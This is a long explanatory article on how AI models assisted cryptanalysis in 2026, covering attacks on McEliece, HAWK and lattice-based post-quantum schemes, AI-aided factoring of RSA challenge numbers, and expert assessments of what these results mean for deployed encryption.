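Anthropic listed several other results more briefly. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. This is a far larger improvement than the AES result, and the attack is practical to run. It doesn't cover the other 11 rounds, however, and Anthropic was still working out its exact limits. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a cipher that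 lost to AES in NIST's competition of the 1990s. Against the SHA-1 fingerprint method and two other designs, its improvements were less than tenfold.

### How often the models succeed

Readers can learn little from a company's two best results about how many attempts failed. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of tests that Anthropic built with academics from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, gives a better idea. One part contains 142 algorithms, and the researchers found no published practical attack on 138 of them. Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, broke at least one variant of 61 of the 142 algorithms. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 37, GPT-5.5 broke 31 and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, broke 24.

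Many of these algorithms are obscure, and a reported break may apply only to a weakened variant. But some of the attacks worked on complete designs. Two Claude models independently found the same way to recover the full key of SpoC, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition for small-device cryptography. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this attack. Mythos 5 also found a flaw in KINDI, a lattice-based encryption system whose designers' argument included a false lemma.

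The models do best against designs that few people have examined closely, as one would expect if their main advantage is that they can keep working on a problem for longer than people do. Researchers have studied AES closely for a quarter of a century, and spending $100,000 on the models produced a small gain against a seven-round version.

### McEliece in August

McEliece is the oldest public-key encryption system that cryptographers still consider safe from quantum computers. Robert McEliece proposed it in 1978. It relies on error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. The key's owner picks a code with a fast repair method and publishes a scrambled description of it. A sender uses that description to encode a message, then damages the result on purpose. In the smallest version of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the system, the sender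 flips 64 of 3,488 bits. The owner can repair this quickly, but to everyone else the code looks random, and no fast method is known for repairing damage in a random code.

McEliece's main drawback is the size of its public keys, the smallest of which takes 261,120 bytes, against 800 for the smallest ML-KEM key. People accepted this because the system had such a good record. Fernandez notes that, until recently, the best way to recover the hidden code of even the smallest version took more than 2^3000 operations. The designers chose key sizes based on a different attack, which tries to correct the errors added during encryption without finding the hidden code.

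*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026), submitted on 7 August, describes a method for telling a McEliece public key from random data. It works on every version of Classic McEliece that NIST had considered. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the method would take an estimated 2^114 to 2^124 operations, compared with 2^151 to 2^287 for the older type of attack. The method needs 13 to 380 exabytes of working memory. It does not decrypt messages, and the designers of Classic McEliece never claimed that their keys look random.

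The researchers sketched a way to extend the method to decrypting messages. One step relies on an unproven assumption, which held in 1,769 of 1,800 partial trials. They could not run the whole attack even on the smallest suitable example.

Other people then tried to turn the method into a way to recover secret keys. Saarinen (2026) estimated how many basic computing steps this would take for each of the five versions in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, which he submitted on 24 August and revised until mid-September. Every estimate is below the level that NIST expects. NIST bases these levels on the number of steps needed to find an AES key by trying every possibility, which it puts at 2^143 for a 128-bit key, 2^207 for 192 bits and 2^272 for 256 bits.

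| Version | NIST's level | Saarinen's estimate | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| mceliece348864 | 2^143 | 2^126.8 | 350 terabytes |
| mceliece460896 | 2^207 | 2^145.2 | 77 petabytes |
| mceliece6688128 | 2^272 | 2^137.5 | 5 petabytes |
| mceliece6960119 | 2^272 | 2^136.7 | 4 petabytes |
| mceliece8192128 | 2^272 | 2^137.5 | 5 petabytes |

The three largest versions, which should be the strongest, turn out to be weaker than the second. This can happen when designers choose key sizes to resist one attack and someone then finds a different one.

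A scheme can miss NIST's level and still be far from breakable. The machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need nearly 5 trillion years to break the smallest version. The estimate depends on certain tests identifying enough of the hidden values, and it leaves out the computing effort of moving data in and out of memory, which could be very large.

Researchers also disagreed about how much computation an attack on McEliece would take. In August, a researcher named Vedenev proposed a key-recovery method. Within days, Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, argued that the method rested on a false assumption and would need more than 2^1500 operations against the largest version of McEliece. In October, Vedenev published a revised attack, said that Apon's objection did not apply to it, and estimated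 that it would take between about 2^90 and 2^99 operations, depending on the version.

Fernandez cites figures as low as 2^89 for one run of the main calculation, which would take the same machine about 20 years. That is uncomfortably close to practical for a system that people expected to last for decades. But a full key recovery might need more than a thousand such runs, and including memory use in the estimate raises the exponent by as much as 30. Researchers had tested the assumptions only on problems with about 10 million unknowns or fewer, and a full-size attack has at least 27,000 times as many. Nobody had recovered a key of the size that Classic McEliece uses.

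AI had a smaller part in this than in the HAWK attack. Ghoshal and colleagues were trying to build a system for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. The attempt failed, and they noticed that the reason also applied to McEliece. By their own account, which Ivezic quotes, they got the main results by trial and error without AI. OpenAI's Codex then checked the results, drafted some of the proofs, wrote code for the experiments and improved the efficiency estimates. The paper made news because of those estimates, so the help was not trivial.

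*HOVER* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that a language model found the main shortcut in a related attack. Saarinen used the attack to recover the keys to five public McEliece challenges. One of them, labelled 252 because a crude search for its key would take 2^252 operations, took 6 minutes and 15 seconds on a laptop. The label makes the result sound more alarming than it is, since nobody would attack a real key by crude search, and Saarinen does not think the method threatens Classic McEliece at its normal sizes.

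### SIKE, which people broke without AI

Candidates have failed late in NIST competitions before. SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key agreement, relied on maps between elliptic curves and had very small keys. Its underlying design dated from 2011. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of review in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Earlier that year, Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a signature system that was a finalist, with an attack that took an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

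Both of these attacks did more damage than Anthropic's attack on HAWK. The SIKE attack runs in polynomial time, so larger keys could not make the design secure, and it broke a version that the designers had proposed for real use. The versions of HAWK meant for real use are still far too hard to break with Anthropic's attack. Because people had already found more damaging attacks in 2022, the HAWK attack doesn't prove that AI can do something to encryption that people can't.

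Castryck and Decru's attack and the attack on HAWK both relied on a connection that had gone unnoticed for years. Castryck and Decru used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the design they broke, and it took another 11 years for someone to see the connection. HAWK lasted three and a half years, and the person who oversaw the attack was not a specialist. AI's advantage in these cases is that looking for such connections takes less effort, including in places where no expert has the time or interest to look.

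### Matthew Green's argument, and a reply

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued the day after Anthropic's announcement that AI had become good at cryptanalysis at about the best possible time. The internet is already replacing its public-key systems, and too few people have studied the problems behind the old or new ones to rule out good attacks. If AI finds a weakness in a candidate replacement, it does little harm, because nobody has to replace anything. A candidate that survives deserves more trust than human review alone would justify.

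He worries less about symmetric ciphers such as AES, whose designers deliberately made them messy, leaving attackers little structure to exploit. He also allows that the good news could fail, either because AI defeats every problem that public-key encryption could use or because we live in what Impagliazzo called Minicrypt, a world where public-key encryption is impossible.

HAWK fits the argument almost perfectly. Its designers withdrew it in a day, and no bank or browser had to change anything. If the same attack had been found five years later, millions of devices might already have been using HAWK to check software updates.

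But models can attack deployed systems as easily as candidates. Anthropic warned in July that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve and might contain serious weaknesses that language models would soon be able to find. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed finding weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). They said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, which supports Green's argument, since those are the standards people are moving to. But that doesn't help anyone who has yet to move, or whose traffic someone recorded before they moved.

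The timing was also worse for McEliece than for HAWK, because the international standards body ISO had adopted Classic McEliece in June 2026, two months before the August paper. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, had recommended it since 2020. On 29 September the BSI advised against using it in new products and otherwise recommended it only for hybrid use with an older system, although it knew of no practical attack on the versions it recommended. Fernandez points out that the older system would not protect against a quantum computer.

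Mullvad, a VPN company, has used Classic McEliece alongside ML-KEM by default in its desktop software since January 2025. An attacker who recorded that traffic would have to break both to read it, and they rely on different kinds of mathematics. Ivezic advises companies with such combinations to keep them, because without McEliece the traffic would depend only on ML-KEM, which is based on lattices.

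## What AI has done against RSA

The November rumours were about RSA, which far more people depend on than HAWK or McEliece. AI is publicly known to have helped factor record-sized numbers and to have reduced the resources needed for two attacks on old 1,024-bit keys. It has not come close to breaking the 2,048-bit keys in common use.

### The 270-digit number

On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored a 270-digit number with the help of Claude. The number, RSA-896, is one of the challenge numbers that the company RSA published to measure progress in factoring. The company once offered $75,000 for factoring it but ended the prizes in 2007. Weis (2026) published the number and its two 135-digit prime factors in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

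Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and a GPU-year is the work one GPU does in a year, so an average of about 1,100 GPUs must have been running. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis used idle GPUs.

The best method known for numbers of this size is the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990. The idea behind it can be shown by factoring 3233. The square of 57 is 3249, which is 16 more than 3233, and 16 is the square of 4. So 3233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) = 53 × 61. Nobody can find a useful pair of squares directly for a 270-digit number, so the sieve assembles one from an enormous collection of smaller pieces. Thousands of chips can search for the pieces separately, but combining the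 pieces means solving a huge system of equations, which is harder to divide up because the machines have to keep exchanging data.

Much of the work in setting a record is therefore fitting the software to the hardware and keeping all the machines busy. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, describes the result as coordinating computing capacity rather than discovering a new algorithm.

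It was the second record that month. The first came on 3 September, when Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) questioned whether Lu had used only "good old pencil and paper". *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language report by kjfriedo, credits GPUs and AI agents. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also lists RSA-270 as factored in 2026. Like RSA-896, that number has 270 digits, but it is one bit shorter.

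Before September, the largest challenge number factored was RSA-250, at 829 bits, in February 2020. Factoring three larger ones in a single year is much faster progress. It is unclear how much of the speedup came from AI, because GPUs would have sped up the work whoever wrote the software.

### How the work grows with the key

The lecture notes of Thomé (2022), in *The Number Field Sieve*, give the standard formula for the sieve's cost. Leaving out a correction term, the number of operations needed to factor n is roughly

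exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. For an 896-bit number, ln n is about 621, and the cube root of 621 is 8.53. The natural logarithm of 621 is 6.43, and 6.43 raised to the power 2/3 is 3.46. Multiplying 1.923 by 8.53 and 3.46 gives about 56.7, and e^56.7 is about 2^82. The same calculation for a 2,048-bit key gives 2^117.

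| Key size | Decimal digits | Operations by the formula | Work compared with RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | 232 | 2^77 | 1/41 |
| 896 bits | 270 | 2^82 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 309 | 2^87 | 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | 617 | 2^117 | 35 billion times |
| 3,072 bits | 925 | 2^139 | 130 million billion times |

Factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 2^35 (35 billion) times as much computation as factoring RSA-896. At 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, the 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years, or roughly 10,000 years on 100 million GPUs.

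The formula is only a rough guide. Its correction term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but nobody knows exactly how large it is at 2,048 bits, which is one reason the usual estimate for such a key is 2^112 and not 2^117. The formula also doesn't account for better chips or for memory, which becomes a serious obstacle at large sizes. In 2009 an international team factored a 768-bit number in just under 2,000 core-years (a core-year is a year's work by one core of an ordinary processor). Scaling that up with the formula gives about 12,000 core-years for an 829-bit number, but the 2020 team needed only about 2,700 because both hardware and software had improved.

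Engineering progress of this kind matters, but 35 doublings would take a lot of it. A better method could do far more. The standard formula for the quadratic sieve, the best general method of the 1980s, gives about 2^146 operations for a 2,048-bit key. Switching to the number field sieve cut that to 2^117, a saving of 29 doublings. Another improvement of that size would bring 2,048-bit keys within reach of a very large computing effort, even if the new method fell well short of polynomial time.

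Nobody has published such an improvement. In a November paper, *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA*, Hittmeir (2026) still calls the number field sieve the asymptotically fastest practical method known and says it is too slow for 2,048-bit keys. Hittmeir's own speed-up applies to keys whose two primes are unusually close together. The trick with squares worked so easily on 3233 because its textbook primes, 61 and 53, are close together. Sound software picks primes that are far enough apart to avoid this weakness.

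The AI-generated papers from Google Research also do not change the estimates. The proof of the sieve's known running time strengthens the support for the formula but does not rule out a faster method. BigGo Finance reports that another paper concerns discrete logarithms, the type of problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, but only in a special case that cryptographers had already abandoned after a fast method appeared in 2014.

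### DeepMind's attacks on 1,024-bit keys

The team behind the 768-bit record expected 1,024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade, according to ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*. Seventeen years later, nobody has publicly factored one. In November 2026, Google DeepMind and academic cryptographers published two papers on reducing the resources needed to attack such keys. AI agents did much of the work under human supervision. The "two weaknesses" in 1,024-bit RSA described in press accounts are not newly discovered flaws in RSA's basic mathematics.

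The first paper is about forging signatures without factoring. The attack dates from 2007 (Schneier, 2026, *Entries Tagged "RSA"*). In September 2026 another group carried it out against a 1,024-bit key, using 1,380 core-years of computing over five months. DeepMind's agents repeated the experiment with the same key and algorithm using 391 core-years. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their own errors (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). The computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 processor cores and 16 GPUs.

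Most of the 3.5-fold improvement came from better code and organization. The researchers estimate that factoring the same key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years. Forging signatures takes much less computation, but it doesn't give the attacker the secret key.

The attacker must also get the system that holds the key to sign about 4 billion values the attacker chooses, which would take 46 days at a thousand signatures a second. The September group used a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs on request. DeepMind used a software imitation and a test target fixed in advance.

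Whether the attack applies to a system depends mainly on how it was built. Normally the signer computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of the message and adds fixed formatting (padding), so an outsider has little control over the number that goes into the RSA calculation. Schneier notes that the attack works only on signatures without padding, and people generally use RSA with padding. But according to DeepMind's paper, one common type of padding no longer makes the attack harder if the attacker controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes. For the shorter fingerprints that most systems use, the researchers estimate that their new method is about 1,600 times faster than the old algorithm, but they have not run it at realistic sizes. Their attack does not apply if the device computes the fingerprint itself.

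Some current services sign values they haven't formatted. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, named privacy services from Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets of the September attack, but called it "not very practical yet". In such services, a server signs a disguised value it can't read. This lets it vouch for a user without learning which site the user is visiting, but it also means the server can't check the value's formatting. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the attack lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. The privacy services share the design weakness, but nobody has demonstrated the attack on keys that large.

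DeepMind's second paper is about factoring many keys at once. Some of the work in the number field sieve can be reused for several numbers of similar size, an idea that the mathematician Don Coppersmith called a factorization factory in the 1990s. In the new version, the preparation would take about as much work as factoring one 1,024-bit key from scratch, and each key after that would take about a thirtieth as much. Factoring 100 keys would therefore take a little over four times as much work as factoring one. This could matter to an intelligence agency with a long list of old keys to break. But nobody has built this version, and the one-thirtieth figure comes from a mathematical model.

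This second problem is about key size. NIST has long barred the use of 1,024-bit keys to make new signatures, but it still lets systems use them to check old ones. Both papers are a concern for organizations that never replaced these keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

### What cryptographers said about a factoring breakthrough

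After the rumour had settled on factoring, Germany's BSI announced on 30 November that it was looking closely into claims that someone had broken RSA-2048. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported this under a headline saying that the agency had warned RSA "may have been cracked". Security agencies review any serious rumour, and the announcement added no evidence for this one. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, described the situation as a "steady stream of speculation on social media".

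The same day, Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer in Paris, said he had obtained a copy of the result Anthropic was about to publish. *Kobeissi Says Anthropic Cryptography Result Does Not Concern RSA* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Yes, there is a result. Yes, it’s very significant." He added that it did not concern RSA and that someone appeared to have found it entirely by prompting Claude. Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said the result would not threaten today's encryption, according to *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026). Kobeissi had read the paper, so he is a better source on it than anyone passing on rumours, but he could speak only about that result, and Anthropic could have others.

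Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in mathematical problems, but ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report on the companies' joint statement of 5 December, does not identify the problems. Stone's *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (2026) points out that the American agencies that had spoken three days earlier named no algorithm either. These omissions do not show whether RSA is affected. Stone found no public evidence that AI has broken RSA-2048, and no lab has announced that it has. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) likewise found only rumour to support a polynomial-time factoring method.

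A secret break is harder to rule out than a public one. Someone who could factor 2,048-bit numbers could prove it by publishing the factors of RSA-2048, another number on the challenge list, without revealing the method. Nobody has done so, but an attacker, or a company trying to avoid a panic, would have good reason to keep the ability secret.

### What a fast method would expose

If someone found a factoring method that was fast at real key sizes, the most immediate danger would be forged signatures. An attacker could calculate the secret key of a company that vouches for websites, issue a false certificate for a bank and pose as the bank to any browser that trusts the company. An attacker could also forge software updates signed with RSA, and a device that accepted one would run the attacker's program.

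Breaking RSA would expose only some past web traffic. Older versions of TLS let a browser send its secret encrypted with the server's RSA key, so anyone who recorded those connections could read them once RSA was broken. Newer connections use elliptic curves or ML-KEM to agree on keys, so breaking RSA would not reveal what they carried. WhatsApp, Apple's iMessage and Bitcoin's signatures do not rely on RSA. A factoring method would not automatically break elliptic curves, which depend on a different problem.

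For stored files, Eisele gives the example of a company that sends a confidential design to a manufacturer every Friday. The company encrypts each file with a fresh AES key, encrypts that key with the manufacturer's public RSA key and sends the two together. The design has to stay secret for ten years. Anyone who copies both today and factors the manufacturer's public key within that time will be able to read the design.

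## Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November 2026

The result Kobeissi had read concerns the lattice systems that are replacing RSA. Anthropic released it on 30 November 2026 in a set of four papers. The main paper, whose title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices*, describes how a quantum computer could attack the type of problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The new method is far faster than earlier known methods on large enough problems, but far slower on problems of the size used in practice.

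Anthropic had shown the work to several cryptographers on 16 November, nine days before Aaronson wrote about "bombshells". According to Aaronson, the company eventually briefed many cryptographers, which probably explains how word got out. He could not see why it didn't publish once the rumours began, since the result put nobody in immediate danger.

### The panel of 21

Several of the people Anthropic consulted belong to the CIRG, which published its assessment on the same day as the papers. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, had reported the group's launch the day before. The group's job is to advise on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and plan for resilience.

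CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They include Peikert, Green, Kalai and Vaikuntanathan, who had all commented publicly on AI and encryption that year. Another member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In 2010 he, Peikert and Oded Regev introduced the structured problem that evolved into the one ML-KEM relies on. The panel is about as well qualified to judge the attack as any group could be, though a few members have good reason to hope it fails.

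The panel denies being "an Anthropic group", Kanchwala reports in *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. It could examine the main attack itself, and it used AI models to make the attack as efficient as possible before estimating the cost. But it had to rely on Anthropic's account of the company's unsuccessful attempts.

### What the main paper proves

ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of solving equations with small random errors in the answers, a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. It uses a structured version, in which the first row of each block of numbers determines the rest.

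Each row of a block after the first is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the number that drops off the end returning at the front with its sign reversed. In a four-row block, if the first row is 5, 2, 7, 1, then the second is −1, 5, 2, 7, the third is −7, −1, 5, 2 and the fourth is −2, −7, −1, 5.

The size of such a system depends on its degree, n, which is the number of rows in a block, and its rank, k, which is the number of blocks along each side of the whole array. All three versions of ML-KEM have n = 256, and their ranks are 2, 3 and 4, which gives 512, 768 and 1,024 unknowns. Lattices built from blocks like these are called module lattices.

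CIRG gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(poly(k) × log n), where poly(k) grows like some fixed power of k. When k is fixed, the work grows quasi-polynomially with n, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. The attack applies to certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE, which has a single block, and of Module-LWE, which can have several.

Ryan explains that whether such an attack succeeds depends heavily on the size of the errors, the rank and the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. According to the paper, the attack is not practical against any version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

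Human researchers had been moving in this direction. In 2025 Shi Bai and four colleagues presented a quasi-polynomial quantum method for a related problem. Their method does not work against ML-KEM, because it needs more data than the known way of converting one problem into the other can supply, and because it requires arithmetic that wraps around at a power of two, while ML-KEM's wraps around at 3,329. Before seeing Anthropic's method, Aaronson, who works on quantum computing, wrote that he expected it to be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally.

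### Exponential and quasi-polynomial growth

Any amount of work can be written as 2 raised to some exponent, and the three main types of growth differ in how fast that exponent rises with n. For a polynomial method, it rises in proportion to log2 n, the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. For an exponential method, it rises in proportion to n. A quasi-polynomial method is in between, with an exponent that rises like a fixed power of log2 n, such as its square or cube.

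For example, an old method might take 2^(n/4) operations, which is exponential, and a new one might take 2^((log2 n)^3), which is quasi-polynomial. These formulas are invented and don't describe real attacks.

| n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^512 |
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^729 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1000 |
| 8,192 | 2^2048 | 2^2197 |
| 16,384 | 2^4096 | 2^2744 |
| 65,536 | 2^16384 | 2^4096 |

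At n = 512, the new method is slower than the old one by a factor of 2^601. The two are equally fast at about n = 9,100, and above that the new method's advantage grows without limit. But at 9,100 each method takes about 2^2275 operations, so nobody could run either. If real keys have n between 256 and 1,024, the new method is slower for all of them.

The example also shows why cryptographers can't ignore a method like this, since a small change in the formula could make a useless method dangerous. Suppose someone improves it so that the exponent is the square of log2 n instead of the cube. At n = 512 it would then take 2^81 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would finish in 28 days, while the old method would still need 11 trillion years.

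### The cost against real keys

CIRG's estimate of far more than 2^1000 quantum operations for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA already rests on assumptions that favour the attacker. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts the running time at longer than the life of the galaxy. This is an understatement, since even 2^1000 operations, at a billion billion a second, would take about 10^275 years.

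The main reason is that the degree, n, is small. Ryan notes that the standardized lattice systems use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack gains its advantage only when the degree is extremely large. The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also add blocks while keeping n at 256, which raises the rank but not the degree.

The rank is in the exponent, so the number of operations grows quickly as the rank increases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack takes 2^(k^2 × (log2 n)^2) operations. With n = 256, that is 2^256 for rank 2 and 2^1024 for rank 4. NIST expects security levels of about 2^143 and 2^272 from the corresponding versions of ML-KEM, so this hypothetical attack exceeds them by a wider margin when the keys are stronger. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support.

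FN-DSA, another lattice signature system that NIST has chosen, doesn't have quite the same protection. Its stronger version doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024, and the attack works better as the degree rises. Ryan includes FN-DSA among the systems whose key strengths cryptographers should now reassess. But 1,024 is still a very small degree for this attack, and FN-DSA relies on a different lattice problem, NTRU.

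CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and considers the key question to be whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. To match NIST's security level for the smallest version of ML-KEM, the attack's computation would have to fall by a factor of more than 2^850. The move from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve, the biggest advance in factoring in decades, reduces the computation for a 2,048-bit key by a factor of 2^29. But the sieves were mature methods, and this attack is new. A single improvement that removed most of its dependence on rank could halve the computation hundreds of times over.

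Some earlier theoretical advances were followed by practical methods, and others were not. Within a few years of the 2002 test for prime numbers, mathematicians had cut its running time from roughly the twelfth power of the number's length to roughly the sixth, but programmers still prefer the older tests. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published the first polynomial method for linear programming, a common type of planning problem, but it was too slow to be useful. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a practical polynomial method, and companies use methods based on it today.

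### Yilei Chen's claim of 2024

Lattice cryptography had a similar scare two and a half years earlier. On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which made a bolder claim than Anthropic's. It described a quantum method that would solve LWE in polynomial time when the errors were small enough compared with the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. Regev had shown in 2005 how to use a solution to LWE to solve other lattice problems, so Chen's method would also have found approximately shortest steps in every lattice, structured or not. The approximation was loose, and the method did not cover the error sizes that ML-KEM uses, but no known quantum method was even close to that fast.

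In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Schneier (2024) urged caution. He quoted a comment that earlier quantum methods for lattices had turned out to be wrong or to work only in simple special cases. He also noted that nobody had tested the method, because it needed a quantum computer.

A commenter on Aaronson's *That IACR preprint* noted that Omri Shmueli had reported a bug and that Chen denied it was a problem. On 18 April, eight days after Chen's paper appeared, Chen announced that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in the ninth step that he could not fix. The step relied on a repeating pattern that the data did not have.

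*Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (Zhang, 2025) proposed a replacement for the faulty step. The paper was on its seventh version by January 2026, which suggests the matter may not be settled.

Like Chen's attack, Anthropic's can't be tested by running it, so it has to be judged by its proof. That proof has a big advantage over Chen's because all four papers come with versions written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Chen's argument would have failed at the ninth step if someone had written it in Lean. Anthropic also gave lattice specialists two weeks with the papers before publication, whereas Chen's readers first saw his paper when it was published.

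Lean checks only the statement typed into it. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a short note by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, warns that a formally correct proof may not match every claim in the published paper. DeMillo raised a similar objection in 1979, when he co-wrote a well-known article arguing that mathematicians come to trust a proof by discussing and reusing it, and that machine-checked proofs of computer programs would not get this treatment. His warning is fair in general, but he doesn't identify a mismatch in the lattice papers that would undermine the main result.

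### Unstructured lattices

The other three papers got much less attention, although they contain better news. CIRG says other findings in Anthropic's collection strengthen the theoretical foundation for encryption based on unstructured lattices.

That foundation consists largely of results like Regev's from 2005. Some instances of a hard problem may be easy, and a system that picks its keys at random might pick those. Regev showed that a method for solving randomly chosen LWE problems would let a quantum computer solve certain other lattice problems in every case, including the hardest. Breaking the random problems would therefore be a much greater achievement than finding a few weak keys. Such results show which problem an attacker would have to solve, but they don't guarantee that a system is secure, because nobody has proved that the hardest cases are hard.

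Anthropic also told CIRG that it had failed to find a better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, or a better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this, together with the stronger foundation, "meaningful evidence" for the post-quantum security of the unstructured systems.

This is a useful type of result that the October papers left out: a failed attack. The same effort found a new attack on structured lattices, so the model was capable of original work in the subject, and its failure on unstructured lattices is more informative than a failure by a model that found nothing. But a failure is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into the attempt. A week of attempts would mean much less than six months. CIRG urged AI labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort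 they spent on each.

Specialists had suspected for years that structured lattices might be weaker. In 2014, researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, revealed that they had abandoned a structured-lattice system called Soliloquy after finding a quantum attack on it. The attack relied on features specific to Soliloquy and does not work on ML-KEM. A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, written soon after NIST chose its first lattice designs in July 2022, included a warning that the special properties of structured lattices might make the underlying problems easier. The November result is the most serious evidence yet that the structure does make them easier, at least for a quantum computer and at enormous sizes.

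### No danger now, less confidence later

Anthropic agrees with the independent cryptographers that the attack poses no practical threat to current systems. But Reuters also reported, in a passage quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the company had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major post-quantum standards. The two statements are compatible because the first is about current systems and the second is about the long term. An engineer deciding whether ML-KEM is safe to switch on this week can rely on the first. A standards body choosing what the world will use in 2050 has to consider the second, as does anyone sending information today that must stay secret until then.

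It is less clear how likely the attack is to become practical. Tsai also quotes a Malwarebytes article, which cites the BBC as reporting that Anthropic said the method could not be extended into a practical threat. This may mean only that the company's researchers tried to extend it and failed. A claim that nobody ever could would be much stronger, and hard to reconcile with Anthropic's lower confidence in the standards.

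Aaronson's first reaction, written before the papers came out, was the most pessimistic. He wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum encryption were not really post-quantum, and that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could "no longer be considered quantumly hard". He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. When he saw that the computation required also rises exponentially with a power of the rank, he added a large qualification, missing from the first version of his post, that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part.

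He also recalled asking in 2022 why NIST was willing to "dance on the ledge" with structured lattices when it could have accepted larger keys. He never got an answer that fully satisfied him. One reason must be that small keys are easier to adopt. A FrodoKEM key is about 13 times the size of a comparable ML-KEM key, and a browser has to send one at the start of every new connection. ML-KEM is now in most browsers, and a system with much larger keys probably would not have spread as quickly. Whether the faster adoption was worth the risk depends on how the attack develops.

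Ryan advises organizations that already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now. They are more likely to expose data by making a mistake in a hurried change of keys or ciphers than by waiting. NIST had made no statement by 1 December, and Ryan expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the result means for the standards. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, preferably by combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. It also strongly urged NIST to standardize more public-key systems with diverse designs, even less efficient ones.

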